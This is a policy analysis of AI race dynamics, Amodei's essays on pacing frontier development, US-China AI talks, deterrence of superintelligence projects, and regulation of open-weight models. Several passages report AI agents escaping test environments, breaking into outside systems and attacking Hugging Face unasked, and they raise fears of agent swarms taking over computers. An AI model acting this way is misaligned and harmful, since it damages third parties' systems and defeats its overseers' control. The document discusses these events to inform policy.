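Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut back on safety. A leader that is far ahead can take more care, but on average this doesn't offset the added risk in close races. Extra teams also tend to add risk, because they narrow the gap between the top two. However, if teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing, more teams can make the race safer, because the most capable of many teams is likely to be very capable and can take more precautions.

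Publishing a frontier model would raise the danger in this race by putting more teams near the front and shortening the lead. But if everyone expected the winner to share its AI, losing would matter less, which would reduce the enmity between teams. In the table, halving the enmity between two well-informed teams cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. So the race model doesn't by itself favour openness or secrecy.

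The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they depend on strong assumptions. One is that a single team wins outright and the race ends, whereas real developers keep releasing new models and overtaking each other. Another is that all the teams understand the danger. A team that thought disaster unlikely would take even fewer precautions.

The teams in the model also can't negotiate or see how careful the others are. The model therefore shows that knowing a rival's capability can be harmful, but it doesn't cover the effect of knowing about the rival's precautions. An inspector who confirms that a rival is being careful could make the race safer.

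Finally, the model assumes that making AI safer always slows development. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, challenges this with the example of OpenAI, which lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, and the company notified more than 100 organisations. A more careful developer might have lost less time. It is plausible that precautions against embarrassing accidents save time, but less plausible that years of basic research into how to control much stronger AI would.

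### How far could the United States slow down alone?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason it gives is that AI began to speed up AI research considerably around that summer. The other is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

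The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

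Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to giving the outside evaluators access. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, recounts the argument in Amodei's essay that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This corresponds to the case in the race model where everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity (*e*) is 1, so the leader's safety level equals its lead. With less enmity, the leader could take more time.

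The November essay rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes American legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and has delayed the start of its next large training run by six weeks. Amodei still wants to talk to China about safety and to keep the chip controls.

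The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve. The figures are medians from a model with a lot of uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

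The project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, since other research continues, though it suspects this figure is slightly too low. By these estimates, a United States lead of around three months would just cover the longer waiting period, but not the "many years" that Lifland thinks safety requires. How long safety will take is therefore a large part of their disagreement, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

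#### What happens to the gap when the leader slows down

The length of the current American lead over China may be a poor guide to how much of it the United States would lose by slowing down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes capabilities that Chinese developers produce themselves from those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or spying. If American progress slows, Chinese progress on the second kind should slow too.

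Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind and American developers slow to half speed. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models, the gap closes in six months. If half of it comes from American models, and that half slows to half speed, Chinese developers advance at three-quarters of their old speed and the gap takes twelve months to close. Better protection against copying would therefore give more time for safety work. tilmanr and Schaeffer prioritise preventing distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

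Parrack argues that America's more important advantage is computing power, where the article puts its lead at about nine to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with 29% of its own computing power. With 57%, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast, and could use the other 43% for safety, security and customers.

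This calculation is encouraging but hard to reconcile with the record. If American research were nearly twice as fast and Chinese developers relied only on their own work, the American lead should have grown quickly, but it has stayed at a few months. Either Chinese developers get a lot from American models, in which case slowing down would slow them too, or computing power gives less of an advantage than Parrack estimates, in which case the United States has less time to spare. Parrack expects the advantage to grow as AI does more of the research, so the record may also understate the future advantage.

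Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If the American total were split equally among four companies, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. American companies could avoid this by coordinating, but competition law currently makes that difficult.

#### Replies to the essays

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against slowing down. This objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, which Amodei's limit is meant to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he also argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing towards superintelligence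 itself.

Other critics distrust Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help it stay ahead. That is a good reason for governments and independent evaluators to enforce any limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of stirring up an AI cold war.

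Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, phones and hospitals. Amodei warns that China could "militarily dominate democracies" with AI-driven drones, but China would also have to obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the units that use them. This is a serious gap in the argument for guarding the lead, except when it comes to cyberattacks.

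Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei warns that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and would be dangerous even if they kept control.

### Deterring a dash for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a different way to stop a race, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems about to gain AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to attempt such a project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb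 the data centres.

The three think that this threat already exists, because large data centres are vulnerable and rival powers would act. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining which actions would provoke which response, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals verify each other's activities. Alongside deterrence, they want to keep chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

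The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a government might not know how close a rival is to automating AI research. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and warns that spies could miss a real breakthrough or raise a false alarm.

Most alarms could be false even if intelligence agencies recognised most real attempts at dominance. Suppose that 1 in 20 suspicious projects is a real attempt, and that agencies recognise 80% of the real ones but also raise the alarm over 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly identify 40 and wrongly accuse 95, so about 70% of the alarms would be false. Each false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

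Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND raise related questions in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), including whether sabotage would work reliably and whether it would lead to a wider conflict. A country could spread its computing power over many sites or put it underground. Stolen or published weights would also survive the destruction of the data centre where they were trained.

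Still, governments may attack whether or not anyone adopts the deterrence proposal as a doctrine. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. A larger lead could therefore make the United States less safe for a time. The proposal may be most useful as a warning to governments that plan to win by a wide margin, since rivals would see this coming and might attack first.

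### Is China racing for the same goal?

China wants to be a leading AI power, but it is less clear that it is also trying to build superintelligence first, which Americans often assume when they argue about the race. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of its later policy, however, concerns the use of AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI or superintelligence.

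Chinese companies are more ambitious in public. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Like similar statements from American companies, these may be partly meant for investors and recruits, but they make it hard to argue that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

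Concern about losing control of AI has also reached high levels of the Chinese government. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2025 lists the loss of human control among its risks. A year later, President Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

The framework isn't binding, and Xi's remark was too general to commit the government to anything. Chinese leaders also have an interest in persuading the country with the lead to slow down. They might still be willing to discuss a safety agreement, but neither the framework nor the remark shows what they would give up for one.

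The public evidence is consistent with China putting most of its official effort into adoption while its best companies pursue AGI with the chips they can get. This differs from the race in the model, where every team wants the same prize and the first to reach it ends the contest. The situation could change quickly, because if China's government saw AI research speeding up in the United States, it could direct more chips and money to one company. American policy therefore has some influence over whether the race becomes the one Americans fear.

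### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and set up a communication channel for incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel in talks the weekend before.

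The Chinese version is nearly the same but keeps the usual name, calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording on AI that both governments published contains no limit on training, no inspections and nothing about open weights. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

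Xi stressed human control, but *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. On 28 September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

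Commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave the two governments a quick way to explain themselves, though it did not limit weapons. An AI channel could do the same if a runaway agent attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was an act of war. It would only help if both governments were willing to talk during a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

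Agreeing to slow down would be much harder, because each country would have to trust or check on the other for years. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than have rules that depend on judging each model's safety. Such limits might also be easier to verify across borders, because large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. But inspectors would find it much harder to detect a better training method, or to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or running experiments.

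## What can governments do about models that anyone can download?

Governments can act on open weights without an agreement with each other. They can't recall copies that people already have, but they can influence which models developers publish, which companies host and buy them, and how well everyone else can defend against misuse. So far, American, Chinese and European rules have left most open-weight releases unrestricted.

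### How American policy changed

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open weights instead of restricting them. It was still concerned that foreign developers could learn design and training techniques from American models, which would undercut the export controls on chips.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the first American export control on model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since anyone could already download something better. Each new best open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models. In May 2025, two days before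 companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models and left the decision to publish to the developer. But parts of the administration were looking for ways to keep Chinese models out. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials considered four measures that year:

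- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations
- an official warning about Chinese developers from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

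Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four.

In June 2026, the US government used export law against American models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The order took effect at once only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It would have achieved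 very little if Anthropic had published the weights, because anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the models.

The launch of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. Senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. They also discussed which models to let federal agencies use. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them, partly through the industry letter, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official,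 described the dispute as a fight over the future of the AI industry that was mostly about money and market power.

The White House finished an AI framework in August but did not plan to publish it. The framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review and does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. The government can still use the options against Chinese models described earlier.

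A commentary in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says this is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. This is right, because review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Developers can't fix an open model after they release it.

### China's open-weight policy

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights but hasn't. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness", and his next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two, although some listeners took Xi's call for openness as a decision in favour of open weights.

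China has several reasons to keep releasing open models. They attract users abroad, who may then buy Chinese cloud services, and they help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption. According to the Jamestown Foundation, open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers weaken Nvidia's hold on the software that developers use.

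Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already watches the platforms they would need to use to reach people. Cyberattacks on China are more likely to end it. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might decide that models nearly as capable as Claude Mythos were too dangerous to release, especially openly.

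Chinese officials have discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June 2026. The options reportedly ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says the leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models. Both accounts could be true if the officials had asked for opinions but not yet given orders.

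#### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

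China prohibits the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibition also covers the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Exports of AI that helps people find software flaws are restricted but not prohibited.

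The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users, as the ministry explained in answers published in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| How the model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence or similar, with approval almost as soon as the developer files |
| It is already public | Outside the controls |
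| A company installs it on computers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer installs it in its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Foreigners use it through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| A small version runs on a user's device | Not an export of the model |

A company would therefore face more scrutiny for installing a restricted model for one Malaysian bank than for releasing the weights to everyone. That makes little sense if the goal is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but more sense if the goal is to monitor commercial technology transfers while keeping the benefits of open release.

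But even an automatic licence requires the developer to file before publishing, so the ministry would know about a release in advance. It could also make approval harder later without creating a new system. The ban on AI that generates malicious code could also affect releases. GLM-5.3 can already build complete exploits, and it is unclear whether the ministry would treat a general model with that skill as prohibited technology or as technology that only helps people find flaws.

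In June, the US government treated a foreigner's access to Claude as an export. China, by contrast, would let foreigners use even a restricted model through an API. That approach could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the Chinese government oversees sensitive transfers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

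Public comments on the draft export controls closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final version. Until they do, companies must register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or transferring control of it to a foreign owner, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared.

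### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement, and those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

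The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, including under attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to open and closed models alike, whatever country they come from.

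The earlier estimate of Kimi K3's training puts it at nearly three times the threshold. It probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as free and open-source if it requires some commercial users to get a separate agreement, as K3's does for large hosting companies.

Enforcement is harder. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw or recall a model. But a Chinese company with no European business could ignore the fine, and a recall order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues consider existing governance frameworks poorly equipped to handle open weights, both for this reason and because users can get around the built-in safeguards.

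A developer can also exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did for Llama 4. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The company would have to test a model it didn't train and whose training data it has never seen. The law therefore gives regulators more power over European businesses that use a foreign model than over the foreign developer or a criminal with a private copy.

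### What each instrument can reach

A government can try to protect people who use a model or people who are attacked with it. Keeping an insecure model off the market protects a company that would otherwise have bought it, but does very little for a hospital that a criminal attacks with the same model. Many arguments about Chinese open weights mix up these two aims.

| Instrument | Who could evade it | Who would bear most of the cost | Nationality or danger |
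|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting or sanctioning developers | Anyone who gets the file from another source | The developer and businesses that use its models | Usually nationality |
| Procurement bans | Contractors that hide or don't know which model they used | Government agencies and their suppliers | Usually nationality |
| Duties on cloud hosts | Users with their own machines or a foreign host | Hosts and small businesses | Either |
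| Testing as a condition of market access | Private users and developers that don't want the market | Developers, testers and waiting customers | Danger, if every model takes the same test |
| Liability | Foreign developers and small hosts that can't pay | Large hosts and domestic developers | Either |
| Controls on domestic releases | Foreign developers and thieves | Domestic developers and their users | Danger |
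| Defence | Attackers who find targets that remain weak | Taxpayers, software makers and other defenders | Danger |

### Blacklists and procurement bans

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, but downloading a file from that company sends it almost nothing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls using export controls against imports a "puzzling idea". But a source close to the administration told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, presumably because cautious businesses would avoid the listed company altogether.

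The example of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, suggests that a listing does much less than this. The Commerce Department put the company on the list in January 2025. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and two major American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to do business with the developer. They would probably keep K3 off large American clouds, because large cloud companies need an agreement with Moonshot to offer it. GLM-5.3's MIT licence doesn't require anyone to deal with Z.ai, so sanctions might affect that model much less. The main sanctions law also exempts "informational materials". A federal judge relied partly on that exemption in 2020 to block President Trump's order against TikTok, but the courts haven't settled whether it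 would cover model weights.

American officials proposed sanctions mainly to punish distillation. *Regulate, Don't Ban* says that using national security law for one company's intellectual property claim is an abuse of that law. It also quotes Nathan Lambert, who thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped train K3. The article proposes sending such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property rights and would at least require the accuser to produce evidence. But these cases usually take more than a year, and the developer would have replaced the model by then. It is also uncertain whether intellectual property law protects a model's answers.

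**Procurement bans** have a firmer basis, since a government can choose its own suppliers. Texas and Australia both banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such bans suit the danger of hidden flaws, because the government is protecting itself and doesn't have to prove that a backdoor exists.

Deciding where such a ban should stop is harder. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. A ban on running Chinese models wouldn't keep out code those models had already written. Banning all such code would require contractors to investigate the history of every program they use. A more practical rule would require them to check the security of important code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

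Procurement rules can also influence the wider market, because companies that want government contracts may drop Chinese models everywhere instead of running separate systems. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure were "slower and more durable" than a ban. A formal ban would normally involve published evidence and a chance to object, but procurement rules could lead companies to drop the models without either.

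### Duties on hosts and liability

Governments could reasonably focus on cloud companies, because most people use the largest models through them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't work and says the firms that provide access to models are often better placed to act. Hosts can watch for misuse and close accounts.

The US Commerce Department already has a programme for restricting foreign technology in American supply chains. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways to use it on hosts. The department could name particular developers, as it did in June 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. Or it could ban a whole category of technology, as it did in January 2025 with Chinese and Russian components for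 connected cars.

A ban on hosting would cost ordinary businesses much more than attackers. Suppose running K3 takes two servers with eight H200 chips each, and a chip rents for $3 an hour. Running the model all year would cost about $420,000, far too much for a small company that used to spend a few thousand dollars on a hosted version. An attacker who needs the model only for a weekend could rent the same machines for about $2,300, or use a foreign host.

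A rule based on nationality would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. An American company could fine-tune Moonshot's K3 and sell it under a new name. The European Commission treats whoever modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For K3, that threshold would be about 10^25 operations, so nearly all fine-tuned versions would still count as Moonshot's under such a test.

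Milder duties may work better. A government could require hosts of any highly capable model to know their large customers, run filters, report serious misuse and disclose how they have tested each model. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but it now states in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated models it doesn't sell directly and leaves this to the customer. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

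**Liability** would make a host pay when a model it offered caused harm. In principle, this encourages the host to drop models whose danger exceeds their value. Suppose a host earns $100,000 a year from a model that has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $50 million breach. The expected liability is $250,000 a year, so the host should make the model safer or stop offering it. But if victims can trace only one breach in five to the model, the expected liability falls to $50,000 and the host will keep offering the model unchanged.

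Strict liability would also put much less pressure on small hosts. A company with $2 million in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is at most $10,000 a year. Dangerous models could therefore move from careful large hosts to careless small ones, unless hosts also had to carry insurance.

Another problem with the executive order that officials considered in 2025 was that it would have required hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models. Nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden backdoor, so a cautious company would have treated the order as a ban. The order would have placed no new duty on a company hosting an American model, even an insecure one. A commentary in Lawfare criticizes the debate for treating Chinese models as either contraband or free competition, and recommends that officials examine the risks component by component.

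Making developers liable would mainly affect domestic ones. An American court could order Amazon to pay for harm caused by Ergo, but would struggle to collect from a Chinese company with few American assets.

### Two proposals for testing

Just Security has published two proposals that begin with testing but lead to very different policies. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would require all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, to pass tests for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. Testing would continue after release, and a regulator could withdraw a model after finding a new flaw. The article discusses several possible testers, including an industry body supervised by the government, private auditors supervised by CAISI, and eventually an international agency.

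China might refuse to submit its models to an American agency. The article replies that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public. Those tests mainly enforce political censorship, but they show that a government can make screening a condition of entering its market. CAISI has also shown that it can test a Chinese model without the developer's permission once the weights are public.

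The bigger problem is that restricting market access does little to stop criminals. If a model failed the cyber test after its weights were public, American companies would have to stop using it, but attackers could continue. The proposal can protect the public only if fear of losing American customers leads the developer to test and fix the model before publishing it. That might work for Moonshot, whose licence lets it earn money from large American hosts. It would have less influence on a developer that publishes under a permissive licence and expects little American revenue.

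The same test may also produce different results for open and closed models, because only closed models keep their filters and monitoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, so a limit that excludes unprotected models with Mythos-level skills would also exclude Kimi. Such a rule would still be based on danger rather than nationality, but it could keep the strongest open-weight models off the market, including American ones.

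*Test, Standardize, Restrict* focuses mainly on Chinese models and proposes that CAISI test each one quickly, work with allied governments and publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department held the results back for months. The article estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, would then turn the tests into voluntary standards that cloud companies and government buyers could adopt. The results would also provide evidence for restricting particular models or uses.

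This part of the plan is useful even if it doesn't lead to restrictions, because customers would learn which models are insecure. Voluntary standards can also become binding. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information began as guidance, and defence contractors now have to follow them.

The proposed standards are less convincing. They would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, all of which the article considers measurable. Testers can measure how often a hijacking attack works, but they can't rule out a backdoor. An ideological test is also easy to abuse, and it has little to do with whether a model writes secure code. The article predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, but GLM-5.2 did well against publicly known hijacking attacks, so the prediction may not hold for the security tests.

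The article's last step is to weaken Chinese developers through tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and sanctions. These measures could delay the next Chinese model but would not affect the current ones. They would also slow careful Chinese developers as much as reckless ones.

### Controls on one's own developers

Governments can control a model most easily before its developer publishes it. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and a government can find, inspect and penalise them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Publication is an obvious one, because no later chokepoint covers every copy.

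Requiring an export licence for each user would be a poor way to control these models. Developers would have to know who was downloading the weights, which would destroy the core of open access, as a commentary in Just Security points out. Licences would also do little to prevent misuse at home. A simpler rule would require a government review before anyone published a model above some level of danger, and let people copy the model freely if it passed.

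A general halt to American open releases could also backfire. Just Security warns that it would steer universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Another commentary in Lawfare rejects the assumption that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. These are strong objections to stopping all releases, but weaker ones to reviewing the few models that would be much more dangerous than anything people can already download.

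A government could limit review to those few by adapting the export rule of January 2025, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. It could use the same benchmark for open releases and review only those that would substantially raise the level of dangerous ability available to everyone. Under this approach, Ergo would have needed only a quick check, while a developer that wanted to publish a model like Fable 5.2 would have faced a full review. The government would also need to set an absolute limit, or a series of small increases could escape review.

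The First Amendment may also limit how the US government can restrict the release of weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free speech protections. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. But programmers write and read source code to express ideas, and nobody reads model weights for that purpose. The Supreme Court has required film censors to decide quickly and to justify any refusal in court. Similar rules for weights would protect developers from indefinite delay and make a licensing system more likely to survive a legal challenge.

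The encryption case also shows that enforcement can come too late. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges, and the government relaxed its controls a few years later. Such software was almost impossible to contain because one person could write it. Frontier models are easier to control because training them still takes thousands of chips.

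National controls can't stop foreign developers, and China has more power than the United States to delay open-weight models. Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model available on 3 December 2026 would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the open-weight lag would have been 177 days by Raschka's measure instead of 93. If China closed its models, defenders could gain nearly three months, which is more than most American measures against users could achieve. But American companies could shorten that delay by publishing stronger models, so a lasting one would need both countries to act.

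### Defence against models already released

Once weights are public, defence is the only measure that helps against every copy. It works equally well whether the attacker uses Kimi, Ergo or a stolen version of Claude, and it doesn't require finding the attacker first.

In cybersecurity, governments can pay people to find and fix flaws in widely used free software before attackers exploit them. They can also set deadlines for installing the fixes. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA began ordering civilian agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using. Such orders would help against tools like Artex.

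If attackers begin exploiting a software flaw five days after the software's maker releases a fix, a hospital that takes 60 days to install the fix is exposed for 55 days. Installing it in 15 days would cut that to 10. Installing fixes faster would bring a similar benefit with every later flaw, while delaying the release of one model helps only once.

Governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This would obstruct a novice no matter which model gave them instructions. A determined buyer could look for a foreign supplier that doesn't check, or split an order between several companies, so screening works best if many countries require it and suppliers share warnings.

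The cost falls on people who did nothing to create the danger. Suppliers pay for screening, hospitals for maintenance staff and taxpayers for much of the rest, while the developer that published the model pays nothing extra. A government could recover some of this cost by charging large AI developers and hosts. Collecting from Moonshot would be harder than collecting from Amazon or Microsoft, but the government could charge the American companies that earn money by hosting Moonshot's models.
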